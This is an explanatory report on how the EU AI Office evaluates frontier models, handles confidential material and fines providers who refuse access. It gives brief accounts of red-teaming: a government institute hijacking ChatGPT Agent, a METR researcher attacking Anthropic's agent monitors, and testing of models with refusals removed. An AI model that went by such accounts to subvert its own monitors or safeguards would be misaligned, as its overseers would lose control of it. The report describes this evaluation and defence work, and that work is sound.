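Claims to secrecy also weaken as the information ages. In a 2018 case about a financial supervisor's file, the Court of Justice held that information is generally no longer confidential once it is at least five years old, according to Agence Europe's *Content of supervision file is not necessarily confidential, says Court*. A company can still show that older information remains commercially important, but a developer that replaces its models every few months would struggle to show this for most of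 its file. Instructions for an attack that still works would have to stay secret for longer, even if the model that produced them was no longer in use.

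## Who handles the material and how securely it is held

Confidential material from model developers can reach AI Office staff, the Office's lead scientific adviser, members of the scientific panel and companies under contract to the Office. Developers also show some of it to outside evaluators they engage themselves.

### Staff and the lead scientific adviser

In July 2026, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI safety unit, which evaluates frontier models, had 36 people. It is one of six units in the Office, but AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, mistook it for the enforcement team for the whole of Europe. That same week, a Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the safety unit had 38 people, regulation and compliance had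 34, and the whole Office had 145. In late September, the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Staff changes or different ways of counting could explain the differences, and there is little sign that the unit has grown since its powers took effect.

It may grow next year. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, described them as a new team that was already starting work, which seems to have been premature. If all 38 went to the safety and compliance units, the two would have

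38 + 34 + 38 = 110 people.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that these units need at least 200 staff. In May, five members from several political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks".

Virkkunen told Parliament, in the reply that Agence Europe reported, that most people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. But recruiting them has been hard. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) found advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Applicants must be EU citizens, and some took other jobs while waiting months for an answer. The UK's AISI pays above normal civil service rates and hires people of nearly all nationalities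 for many technical roles. It had about 250 staff at the time, and at least two people had left the AI Office to join it that year.

The Office also took a long time to fill its senior posts. The safety unit had no head from the Office's creation until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce an appointment until August 2026. The adviser would focus on testing and evaluating models with the safety unit, according to the job advertisement quoted by Euronews (2025).

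The post went to Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes his field as the verification and control of stochastic systems, which behave partly at random. He should be well placed to judge what a test result proves. The university also lists innovation among the areas he will support, so he shares the Office's double role of supervising AI and promoting it.

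### The scientific panel

Most of the panel's 60 members work at universities, and the others work at research, civil society or public-sector organisations, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. No country may have more than three members, and at least 80% of members must come from countries in the EU, the European Free Trade Association or the European Economic Area.

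artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains how the panel decides. A qualified alert needs a simple majority, but a third of the members can authorise a request that the Commission demand information from a provider. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act on an alert, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

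Panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. They may not work for a provider or have a contract with one during their term. Past work for providers is allowed, and the panel would be much weaker if it were not. For example, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before release.

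Some members also have ties to the Office. In November, three months after the Commission announced Abate's appointment as adviser, its page still listed him as a member, though the page may have been out of date. If he holds both positions, he is advising the Office from inside while belonging to a body meant to give it independent warnings. Another member, Adam Gleave, co-founded FAR.AI, which now works for the Office under contract, so he should stay out of any advice on that work. The Act requires the Office to manage such conflicts.

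### Contractors, and evaluators whom providers choose

The Office hires contractors for much of the expertise it lacks. The Commission's tender notice for technical assistance on AI safety divides the work into six contracts. Five cover types of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and risks to society more broadly. The sixth covers software and cloud support for testing models that act as agents. The contractors on the five risk contracts develop tests that only the Commission may see. On request, they also run complex evaluations, such as uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person do something dangerous.

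FAR.AI won the contract on weapons, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on governance and risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. The consortium will produce threat scenarios, tests and assessments of frontier models over three years. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, leads a similar project on social risks, which runs until the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and Algorithm Audit. Technopolis had earlier helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice.

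The same few organisations appear repeatedly. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on manipulation risks, and SecureBio already had a contract to develop biological tests for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (SecureBio, 2026). Sharing a supplier means that neither the EU nor the US has to start from nothing, but a break-in at SecureBio could expose both sets of tests.

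Providers also use outside evaluators. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter generally commit to having independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. The provider chooses these evaluators, decides what they see and protects its secrets by contract, so it has less reason to worry about them than about the Commission's experts. But evaluators who need the provider's permission to test its next model may hesitate to offend it, so the public has more reason to worry about them.

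### How the Commission appoints an expert

Article 4 of the procedural regulation gives the Commission several ways to find experts for an evaluation. It can publish a call with selection criteria and use the responses to build a standing list, from which it can later appoint people without a new call. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also hire experts under the EU's ordinary procurement rules, which would probably allow it to use its contractors, including FAR.AI, although it signed at least some of those contracts before the regulation existed.

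Article 3 requires the European Commission to consider whether an expert is independent. The Commission looks at any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with others, and at earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission. It also looks at the expert's contracts with the provider under examination or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

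Officials must examine the 12-month period, but a contract within it does not bar an appointment. Suppose the Commission wants to appoint a small laboratory to evaluate the model made by Boreal, the invented company, and the laboratory finished a contract with one of Boreal's rivals eight months ago. The Commission must take that contract into account but may still appoint the laboratory. If the contract had ended 13 months ago, officials could still consider it, because the regulation says "at least" 12 months.

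A researcher's shares in a developer may matter more than old contracts with it. Someone who left three years ago might still own part of the company, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to list on the stock market. The regulation does not mention an individual's shares, except perhaps under "shared ownership", so the Commission relies on the declaration to learn about them.

Experts must commit to keeping sensitive information confidential, intact and available to the Commission. The legal duty of secrecy that binds officials also applies to them. Before appointing experts, the Commission must assess whether they have information security protocols or access to somebody else's, and they must maintain suitable protocols until the appointment ends. The regulation sets no minimum standard for these protocols, so security could range from a professor's university laptop to a company's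 guarded servers, depending largely on how strict the Commission is.

Boreal can send the Commission "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert lacks the necessary expertise, independence or objectivity. It cannot veto the appointment, and the regulation does not pause the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. The regulation also does not expressly require the Commission to tell Boreal who the experts are before they start. The criteria on which a provider may comment do not mention security, but Boreal could argue that careless handling of secrets shows a lack of the diligence that the Act requires.

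The Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt after a material change, or who no longer protects confidential information adequately. It may also dismiss an expert if the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. This standard is very hard to meet, since a provider will rarely have proof of another company's dealings. The clause cites the wrong paragraph for those observations, but its meaning is clear enough.

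### The shortage of independent evaluators

People learn to test frontier models mainly by working at the companies that build them, or at organisations those companies give access to. A strict ban on ties to them would exclude many of the best candidates. It would also conflict with the Code, because any contract to test a provider's model could count against an outside evaluator when the Commission next needs an expert.

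An evaluator who hopes for more work from Boreal may be too lenient, which mostly affects the public. One who works for Boreal's rival may be too harsh, or may later use something seen at Boreal to solve a problem for the rival, perhaps without realising it, and this mostly affects Boreal. Removing anyone with a recent contract from the evaluation, while still letting them help design tests in general, would prevent much of both problems.

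The independence rule covers only ties to providers. SaferAI helped to organise an open letter in July that called on the Commission to use its new powers with confidence, and its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, said the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. SaferAI is also part of the consortium that will assess those models. A provider could complain that an advocate of firm enforcement should not gather the evidence for it. This objection is weaker than one based on a financial tie, because the Commission can require evaluators to record their tests and can have someone else repeat them. But if the Commission plans to fine a company based on an evaluation, it would be wise to choose evaluators who have not campaigned on the subject.

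### Can the Commission keep the material safe?

The Commission's general security rules govern how it stores what providers send, because the procedural regulation has no rules on storage. A 2017 decision covers the Commission's computer systems, and a 2023 regulation requires all EU institutions to manage cyber risks and to report significant incidents to CERT-EU, their shared cybersecurity service, within 24 hours.

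A 2015 decision sets stricter rules for classified information, which has four levels. Anyone who handles the upper three needs a security clearance. Business secrets do not automatically fall under these rules, but the Commission could probably classify a frontier model's weights, because their theft could harm the EU's security. It would still need a secure place to run the model, with a rack of specialised chips rather than just a room for reading documents.

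The Commission disclosed two breaches in early 2026. On 30 January it found traces of an attack on the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. The attackers may have obtained the names and phone numbers of some staff, though the Commission said it had cleaned the system within nine hours and found no compromised phones. On 24 March it discovered an attack on the cloud infrastructure behind its public websites. The attackers took data from that infrastructure, but the Commission said its internal systems were unaffected. CERT-EU traced this second attack to a tampered version of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, which had given the attackers a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud account.

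Neither attack is known to have exposed material from AI developers, and both happened before the Office sent its first formal requests. A list of phone numbers is also very different from a store of model weights. But the March attackers got in through a supplier's software, and the AI Office now relies on several suppliers, including one for cloud support.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a frontier model's weights and defines five levels of security. The third should stop most criminal gangs and malicious insiders, and the fifth should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Sending a copy to the Commission would increase both the number of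 systems holding the weights and the number of people with access. The Commission has not publicly shown that it could protect weights at the third level, let alone the fifth.

Providers therefore have good reason to worry about giving the Commission a copy of a model's weights. A thief would need to breach only the less secure of the two stores, and the provider would have no control over the one in Brussels. The Commission can fairly reply that developers have security failures too. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. The Commission can also argue that a regulator that tests a model only on the provider's machines has to trust the company it is supposed to be checking. These arguments support stronger checks on the provider's machines, but they do much less to justify a second copy of the weights, because a leak at Anthropic does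 not make the Commission's servers any safer.

### Testing without taking a copy

If the weights stay with the provider, how far evaluators can trust their results depends on the method.

| Method | Where the weights are | Whom or what the evaluators must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access through an API | On the provider's servers | The provider, to run the right model |
| Work on the provider's premises | On the provider's servers | The provider, though evaluators can inspect machines and question staff |
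| Controlled remote workspace | On servers of the provider or a neutral host | The host, to run the evaluators' code unchanged |
| Secure hardware | Encrypted, except inside protected chips | The chip's maker, and anyone who can physically reach the machine |
| Secure multi-party computation | Split mathematically between several computers | The computers' owners, not to combine their parts |
| Zero-knowledge proof | On the provider's servers | The provider, to have committed to the right model at the start |

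Remote access has the best record with frontier models. In September 2025 OpenAI described how AISI and CAISI had tested its products without needing a copy of the weights. AISI received versions of models that did not refuse requests, along with unpublished details of the safeguards, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

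Work inside a company is rarer. In early 2026 a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. An outsider with only API access could not have examined those systems. But such visits depend on the company's goodwill unless a regulator can order them, and an evaluator who spends weeks among a company's engineers may start to see things as they do.

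In a controlled workspace, evaluators submit code, the host runs it next to the model, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, helped outside researchers study the recommendation algorithms of LinkedIn and Dailymotion in roughly this way, though those systems are much simpler to examine than a frontier language model. Evaluators could retrain Boreal's model in such a workspace, after checking the model file's fingerprint to confirm that Boreal had not swapped the file.

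Secure hardware could also hide the Commission's questions from the provider. Some recent chips can run a model in a protected area that even the machine's operator cannot normally read. OpenMined tested this in a pilot with AISI and Anthropic, which ran one side's test questions on the other side's model without either side seeing the other's material. The pilot showed that the procedure works with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but did not test it on a frontier model. Speed should not be a serious obstacle, since a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip found that protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

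Physical access is harder to guard against. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. They could also fake the evidence that an Nvidia chip was running in protected mode. If the machine stood in Boreal's data centre, Boreal could in principle carry out the same attack. A neutral site that both sides guarded would be safer, but it would take money and time to build.

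Cryptography can reduce the need for trust further, at a high cost in speed. In secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a meaningless-looking part of the data and calculate the answer together. A 2023 system called PUMA ran LLaMA-7B, a small open model, in this way and took about five minutes for each token. A thousand-word answer has about 1,300 tokens, so it would have taken

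1,300 × 5 minutes = 6,500 minutes,

or about four and a half days. Later systems are probably faster, but frontier models are also far larger. Zero-knowledge proofs solve a narrower problem, by letting a provider prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That is too slow for every answer in a large evaluation, but evaluators could ask for proofs of a random few to discourage cheating.

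The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access as part of its plan on cybersecurity and AI, after the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to gain access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. For now, the sensible default is a workspace on the provider's servers, with spot checks that it contains the right model. The Commission should take its own copy of the model only if it has specific grounds to suspect tampering and has storage that outside security experts have tested.

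None of these methods protects documents that the Commission already holds. Full answers to its August questions about security, for instance, could be very useful to a thief. In future the Commission could agree to read the most sensitive security plans at the provider's offices and take away only its notes. Officials must read the documentation of some police AI systems on site in the same way.

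## When secret material becomes evidence

Once the Commission accuses a provider of breaking the AI Act, the provider has a right to see the evidence, some of which may be other people's secrets. The evidence may include a rival's test results, or a complaint from a customer who doesn't want the provider to see it. It may also include test questions that an outside evaluator wants to reuse, or a log that could identify the whistleblower who copied it because only three people had access. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone access to their own file "while respecting the legitimate interests of confidentiality", but it does not specify how to do both.

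The European Commission tried to answer that in Articles 7 to 9 of its procedural regulation. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no preliminary findings against a model provider, so nobody has tested these articles yet. They come mostly from competition law, where companies and the Commission have disputed the same questions for decades.

### The accusation and the reply

Before it can fine a provider, the Commission must send preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to answer. Under Article 7, the provider must answer in writing within a period set by the Commission, which must be at least 21 days. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The draft allowed only 14 days, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and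 up to two months in complex cases.

The reply may not exceed 50 pages. At the permitted maximum of 4,700 characters a page, that is

50 × 4,700 = 235,000 characters,

or roughly 39,000 words, so the limit is less harsh than it sounds. Annexes do not count if they only supply evidence and are proportionate in number and length. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive the limit in difficult cases, but the final text has no waiver. The equivalent rules under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the largest online platforms, do allow extra pages where keeping to the limit would be "exceedingly difficult", as Linklaters' *DMA Insight 6 the final Implementing Regulation has been adopted* explains.

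The 21-day deadline may be a bigger problem for the provider than the 50-page limit. A provider can see the file only after it receives the preliminary findings, and only if it asks. The regulation does not pause the deadline while the two sides settle who may read what. If that took two weeks, the provider might have one week left to use what it found in the file. It can request more time, and should probably do so on the first day.

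### Who may read the file

Article 8 gives the provider's own staff much less than it gives the outside advisers whom the provider hires.

| Material | The provider's own staff | Its named outside advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that the preliminary findings mention | Redacted copies | Full text |
| Other documents that the Commission collected | Redacted copies, in exceptional cases | Full text |
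| Documents whose disclosure even to advisers would do too much harm | A redacted copy, if the findings mention the document | A partly redacted copy, or nothing |
| Internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel and national authorities | Nothing, unless the Commission discloses them to prove a breach | The same |

The advisers can be lawyers, economists or technical experts. The provider must give the Commission their names in advance and cannot choose its own employees, which excludes in-house lawyers as well as engineers. The advisers must follow the "terms of disclosure", a Commission decision that sets out how they may read the documents and for how long. The Commission can send the documents electronically or require the advisers to read them at its offices. Advisers may not tell the provider what the documents contain, and may use them only in this case and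 related ones under the AI Act.

An adviser who joins the provider or one of its competitors during the investigation, or within three years after it, must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. This rule protects less than it seems to, because the regulation does not forbid the move and advisers can still remember what they read.

If the advisers find something that the provider's staff need to see, they can ask the Commission for a redacted version to pass on. They can also ask to bring in more outside advisers. They have only one week from receiving access, and must show that the extra disclosure is indispensable to the defence. Suppose the file has 20,000 pages and the provider has named five advisers. To read everything in time, each would have to get through

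20,000 ÷ (5 × 7) ≈ 570 pages a day.

The Commission can extend deadlines that it sets itself, but the regulation fixes this one, so an extension looks doubtful.

The Commission can also provide redacted documents instead of making full disclosure to advisers, if this avoids disproportionate delay or administrative work. A provider could reasonably object if the Commission did this with the most important documents.

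### Claiming that something is secret

Under Article 9, the Commission can require whoever supplied a document to mark what they consider a business secret or otherwise confidential, and to name the people or companies concerned. It can then set a deadline for the supplier to justify each confidentiality claim, provide a redacted copy and briefly describe what each redaction removes. If the supplier fails to do so, the Commission may choose to treat the information as not confidential, though a missed deadline would be a poor reason to reveal a valuable training method.

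The Commission may also decide that the information is not secret, or that an overriding interest justifies disclosing it anyway. It then tells the supplier that it will disclose the information unless the supplier objects within one week. If the supplier objects, the Commission can adopt a reasoned decision setting a disclosure date at least a week after it notifies the supplier. The supplier can use that week to ask an EU court for an urgent order. CCIA Europe wanted more time for objections when many documents were in dispute, but did not get it.

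By volunteering a document, a person agrees that the accused provider may get access to it under Article 8. This could deter small companies that build products on someone else's model. Uuk warned that a provider might punish such a company for complaining by charging it more, degrading its access or cutting it off. He wanted the regulation to treat a complainant's identity as confidential by default, but the Commission added no such clause. A complainant can still argue that its name is "other confidential information".

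That would keep the name from the provider's staff, but the outside advisers normally see the file without redactions. To hide a whistleblower's name from them too, the Commission would have to use its power to withhold material in exceptional circumstances. It should do so readily, because a name rarely helps the defence much. Removing the name may not be enough, because a document's contents can reveal its source, as happened to Stanley Adams. A log that only three engineers could open would be just as easy to trace.

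### A rival's benchmark

For each document, the Commission has to weigh the provider's need to see it against the harm disclosure would do to the supplier. The outcome depends partly on who would read the document, since a rival's engineers could use a secret that an outside lawyer could not.

Suppose Boreal, the invented company, reported that its model solved 6% of a set of hacking tasks, and rated the risk as low. Austral, an invented rival, tests its own and its competitors' models on 300 similar tasks that it has never published. Austral sends the Commission a report in which Boreal's model solved 46% of these tasks, and the Commission cites this as evidence that Boreal understated the risk. Austral asks the Commission to keep the whole report from Boreal.

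The Commission should refuse to hide the 46% from Boreal. Boreal cannot answer an accusation without knowing what it is, and the figure reveals little about Austral. The Commission can black out the report's scores for Austral's own unreleased model, which would interest Boreal a great deal but have almost no bearing on whether Boreal understated a risk.

The tasks are harder to handle. Boreal has good reason to ask whether they are fair, but if its engineers saw them, they could train the next model on them, making the benchmark worthless to Austral and the Commission. Boreal's outside experts can read the tasks and look for errors, but they could not safely run the tasks on Boreal's model through the ordinary API, because the questions would end up in Boreal's logs.

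Then there is the method. Suppose Boreal gave its model one attempt at each task, while Austral gave it ten and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. If the model has a 6% chance on every attempt, and each attempt is independent of the others, its chance of solving a task in ten attempts is

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46.

Both companies could therefore have measured the same ability correctly. Boreal's best defence is the line in Austral's report that gives the number of attempts. If Austral has blacked out its method, only the outside experts can see that line, and they should ask for a version that reveals it. The number of attempts is hardly a valuable secret, so the Commission ought to agree, and it can overrule Austral if necessary.

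Boreal might still lose. An attacker can try more than once, so a test with a single attempt was arguably too weak for a report on risk. But Boreal would then be accused of choosing a poor test rather than giving a misleading figure, and it would need a different defence.

If the Commission decided it could not reveal the method at all, it probably could not rely on the 46% figure. In *Hoffmann-La Roche v Commission* (1979), the competition case that arose from Adams's evidence, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use a document against a company if keeping it secret prevents the company from answering it properly. The Commission could instead test Boreal's model itself and rely on its own results.

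### From AKZO to the data room

The EU's early rules on competition procedure gave accused companies no right to see the case file. According to Huijts (2025), in *Reform of Regulation 1/2003 and Access to the File*, judges developed that right from the right to be heard and the principle that both sides should have equal means to argue their case, and legislation followed later.

The method for settling disputes over secrecy comes from *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (case 53/85), which the Court of Justice decided in 1986. ECS, a small British competitor, had accused the chemicals group AKZO of trying to drive it out of the market. The Commission gave ECS some papers that AKZO considered confidential, and told AKZO only afterwards, too late for AKZO to stop it. The court annulled the Commission's decision. The glossary entry *AKZO Procedure* explains that the Commission has since had to tell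 the supplier of the information what it intends to disclose, let the supplier object, and give reasons if it still wants to go ahead. The court later extended this protection in the SEP gas case.

Article 9 follows these steps but leaves out two safeguards. In competition cases, rules from 2001 (quoted in a judgment published by Sdu) required the Commission to give reasons when it first told a company what it planned to disclose. Under the AI regulation, it must give reasons only after an objection. Competition cases also have a hearing officer, an official outside the investigating team who rules on confidentiality claims. The Court of Justice considered how far that role extends in *Evonik Degussa v Commission* (2017). The AI regulation names no such officer, so the officials who build the case may also decide which secrets it needs.

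Two soda ash cases from 1995 limit how far secrecy can restrict the defence. The Commission had accused the chemical companies Solvay and ICI of dividing the market between them, but had not let either see potentially useful documents from the other. According to the legal database Lexploria, the Court of First Instance held in *Solvay* that the Commission alone cannot decide which documents are useful to the defence, and must let a company's advisers examine the relevant ones where the economics are complex. In *ICI*, Lexploria reports, the court added that protecting business secrets does not justify refusing to provide even a redacted copy or a list of the documents. A later court hearing cannot undo the harm of withholding them. The Commission lost both cases, so a provider accused on the basis of a rival's data could cite them as precedents.

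In large cases, suppliers can spend thousands of hours and hundreds of thousands of euros preparing redacted copies for this access, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *A new pitch for EU Antitrust*. The Commission and the companies therefore began to use data rooms, physical or virtual, where a few outside advisers can read sensitive documents without passing them on. The DMA rules of 2023 made this the normal method. Under these rules, the company receives redacted documents and, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The First Implementing Regulation of the DMA* (2023), only a few named advisers can see the full file.

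The AI regulation uses much the same model. In October the Commission proposed extending it to the AI systems the AI Office supervises, such as ChatGPT, and took comments until 9 November (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### Evidence that the accused's staff cannot read

Critics say that this model forces a company to leave its defence to people who may not understand the evidence. Hogan Lovells reports that respondents to the Commission's consultation on reforming competition procedure said outside advisers are "not always" able to assess documents properly, and that they also expected higher legal bills. Huijts worries that copying the DMA's approach could weaken due process in competition cases.

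The objection is stronger for frontier AI than for most cartel cases. An outside economist can learn a lot about a chemicals market from price lists and sales figures, but the people who know why a model scored badly on a test are usually those who trained it, and few outsiders have comparable experience. In the Boreal example, the experts only had to notice how many attempts Austral had allowed. If the explanation were a quirk in Boreal's own software, they might not know what to look for, and they could not show Boreal's engineers the full report to find out.

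CCIA Europe made the opposite criticism of the same article, saying that it lets too many people see source code and trade secrets, and wanted access limited to a need-to-know basis. That position makes sense for companies that may supply evidence against someone else, but the same companies would want to see far more if they were accused.

The Commission has a fairly good reply to the critics. The provider's staff get redacted copies of every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, and the outside team can include technical experts as well as lawyers. Of the 23 respondents who gave the Commission a meaningful view on the two main options for competition cases, 14 preferred this arrangement and only 4 preferred letting outside advisers alone see the documents. The accused provider will probably have supplied most of the file itself, so the problem is confined to a small number of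 documents from rivals, customers, evaluators and informants.

Those few documents could still decide a case. If a finding depends on a secret test, the Commission should run its own evaluation and tell the provider how many attempts it allowed, what tools the model had and how it scored the answers. It could keep most of the questions secret and release a few as examples. The provider's engineers could then examine the method, and a rival would not have to show its benchmark to the provider.

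## Refusing access: penalties, defences and courts

The Commission can fine a provider for refusing to answer questions or open its model, even if the model turns out to be safe and the company has followed every other rule. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the text now in force, with four separate grounds for a fine:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the AI Act
- failing to comply with an information request, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
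- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, but the Commission does not have to prove a second breach. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, makes the same point in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

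### How large the fine can be

All four grounds have the same maximum:

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The turnover is that of the preceding financial year.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
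| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. Even a start-up with no revenue could in theory be fined that much. However, the Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so a week's delay should lead to a far smaller fine than a year of refusal.

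Christoph gives a lower maximum fine for refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but this does not match Article 101. The figures probably come from Article 99, which applies them to companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify products. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion that relied on these figures would expect a maximum fine of €200 million, but the actual maximum is €600 million.

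Christoph also calculates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion, assuming the whole group's turnover counts. Article 101 of the AI Act refers only to the provider's turnover. In competition law, the Commission can also count the parent company's turnover, and it would probably try to do so here. A small AI laboratory inside a large group would have good reason to contest this.

### No daily penalty

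Once a company has decided to pay a single fine, it has little reason to comply. In competition cases the Commission can add a penalty for every day of refusal, and in 2020 it threatened Meta with €8 million a day over a request for documents.

The AI Act does not seem to let the Commission impose periodic penalty payments. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" where it explains how to set the amount, and the procedural regulation mentions such payments in its rules on time limits, but neither text authorises the Commission to impose one or sets a rate. The words look like leftovers from other EU laws. A penalty needs a clear legal basis, so a court would probably annul one that rested on these mentions.

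At €8 million a day, a penalty would reach €600 million after

600 ÷ 8 = 75 days,

and would then go on growing, whereas the fine under the AI Act would not. The Commission could adopt a new access decision and impose a second fine if the provider refused again. But each fine would need its own preliminary findings and reply, so each round would probably take months.

### Restrictions, recalls and commitments

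The Commission can also act against the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, it may request measures to reduce that risk. It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

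A provider that blocks an evaluation may also prevent the Commission from ordering safeguards, since that power depends on what an evaluation has found. The Commission could still test the public version of the model, or go straight to a restriction or recall, for which Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Refusing access could therefore expose a provider to a more severe measure than the one it wanted to avoid, although the Commission would need other evidence, such as incident reports, to justify a restriction or recall.

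Withdrawing or recalling a model that customers reach through an API would mostly mean switching off access in the EU. This would also hurt European companies that had built products on the model, so the threat is less credible the more popular the model is. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and advises software developers to make it easy to switch models.

The Commission and the provider can also settle. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during a structured dialogue to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour without admitting a breach. The Commission can reopen the case if the provider breaks its promise, if it gave the Commission misleading information,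 or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

A settlement can make a model safer within weeks, but it may end the case before anyone has tested the model properly. If the dispute is about what the model can do, the Commission should insist on an evaluation before settling, because otherwise it cannot tell whether the promised safeguards are enough.

### Emergency orders

The European Commission gave itself a faster option in Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation. Before opening proceedings for a fine, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

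Such an order could work well when a provider refuses access. Suppose the scientific panel warns that the invented company Boreal's model can break into hospital networks, and Boreal then ignores an access decision. The Commission could easily show that Boreal had failed to give access, which is itself an infringement, and could use the panel's warning to show urgency. It might then suspend the model in the EU until evaluators had tested it.

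The legal basis for interim measures is doubtful, though. The Act required the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fine proceedings, but its articles on supervising model providers do not mention interim measures. In competition law and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), legislators put the power to order them in the main law. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that Article 5(3) only provides a procedure for urgent cases. It would need a similar argument to fine a provider that ignored an emergency order, because Article 101 lists measures under Article 93 but not interim measures.

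A provider would gain little by waiting for the Commission's time to run out, because the five-year limit for imposing a fine starts only when the refusal ends. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and any attempt to enforce payment restarts that period.

### Can the Commission treat a refusal as proof?

The AI Act punishes a provider for refusing access, but neither the Act nor the procedural regulation lets the Commission presume from the refusal that the provider has broken another rule or that its model is dangerous. The procedural regulation lets the Commission draw a conclusion from silence only when a supplier fails to justify a confidentiality claim.

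Under the EU's foreign subsidies rules, which the Commission used to inspect Temu, a company that withholds information or refuses an inspection can have its case decided on the facts available. The result may be worse for the company than if it had cooperated. The AI Act contains no explicit rule of this kind, and a court would be reluctant to read one into it because EU legislators wrote one explicitly into the subsidies rules.

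Fines alone are a weak deterrent for a company with something serious to hide. If Boreal's turnover is €20 billion, it can be fined up to €600 million for refusing access, and the same maximum applies to the breach that an evaluation might uncover. Refusing also keeps the finding from becoming public and makes it harder for the Commission to justify a recall. Boreal would lose most of that advantage if the Commission could treat the refusal as proof of the breach.

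But a company may refuse for innocent reasons, such as fear of a leak. Suppose that one in five models under suspicion has a dangerous ability. Half of the providers of such models refuse access, and so do one in ten of the others. The probability that a model has the ability, given that its provider refused, is then

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.56.

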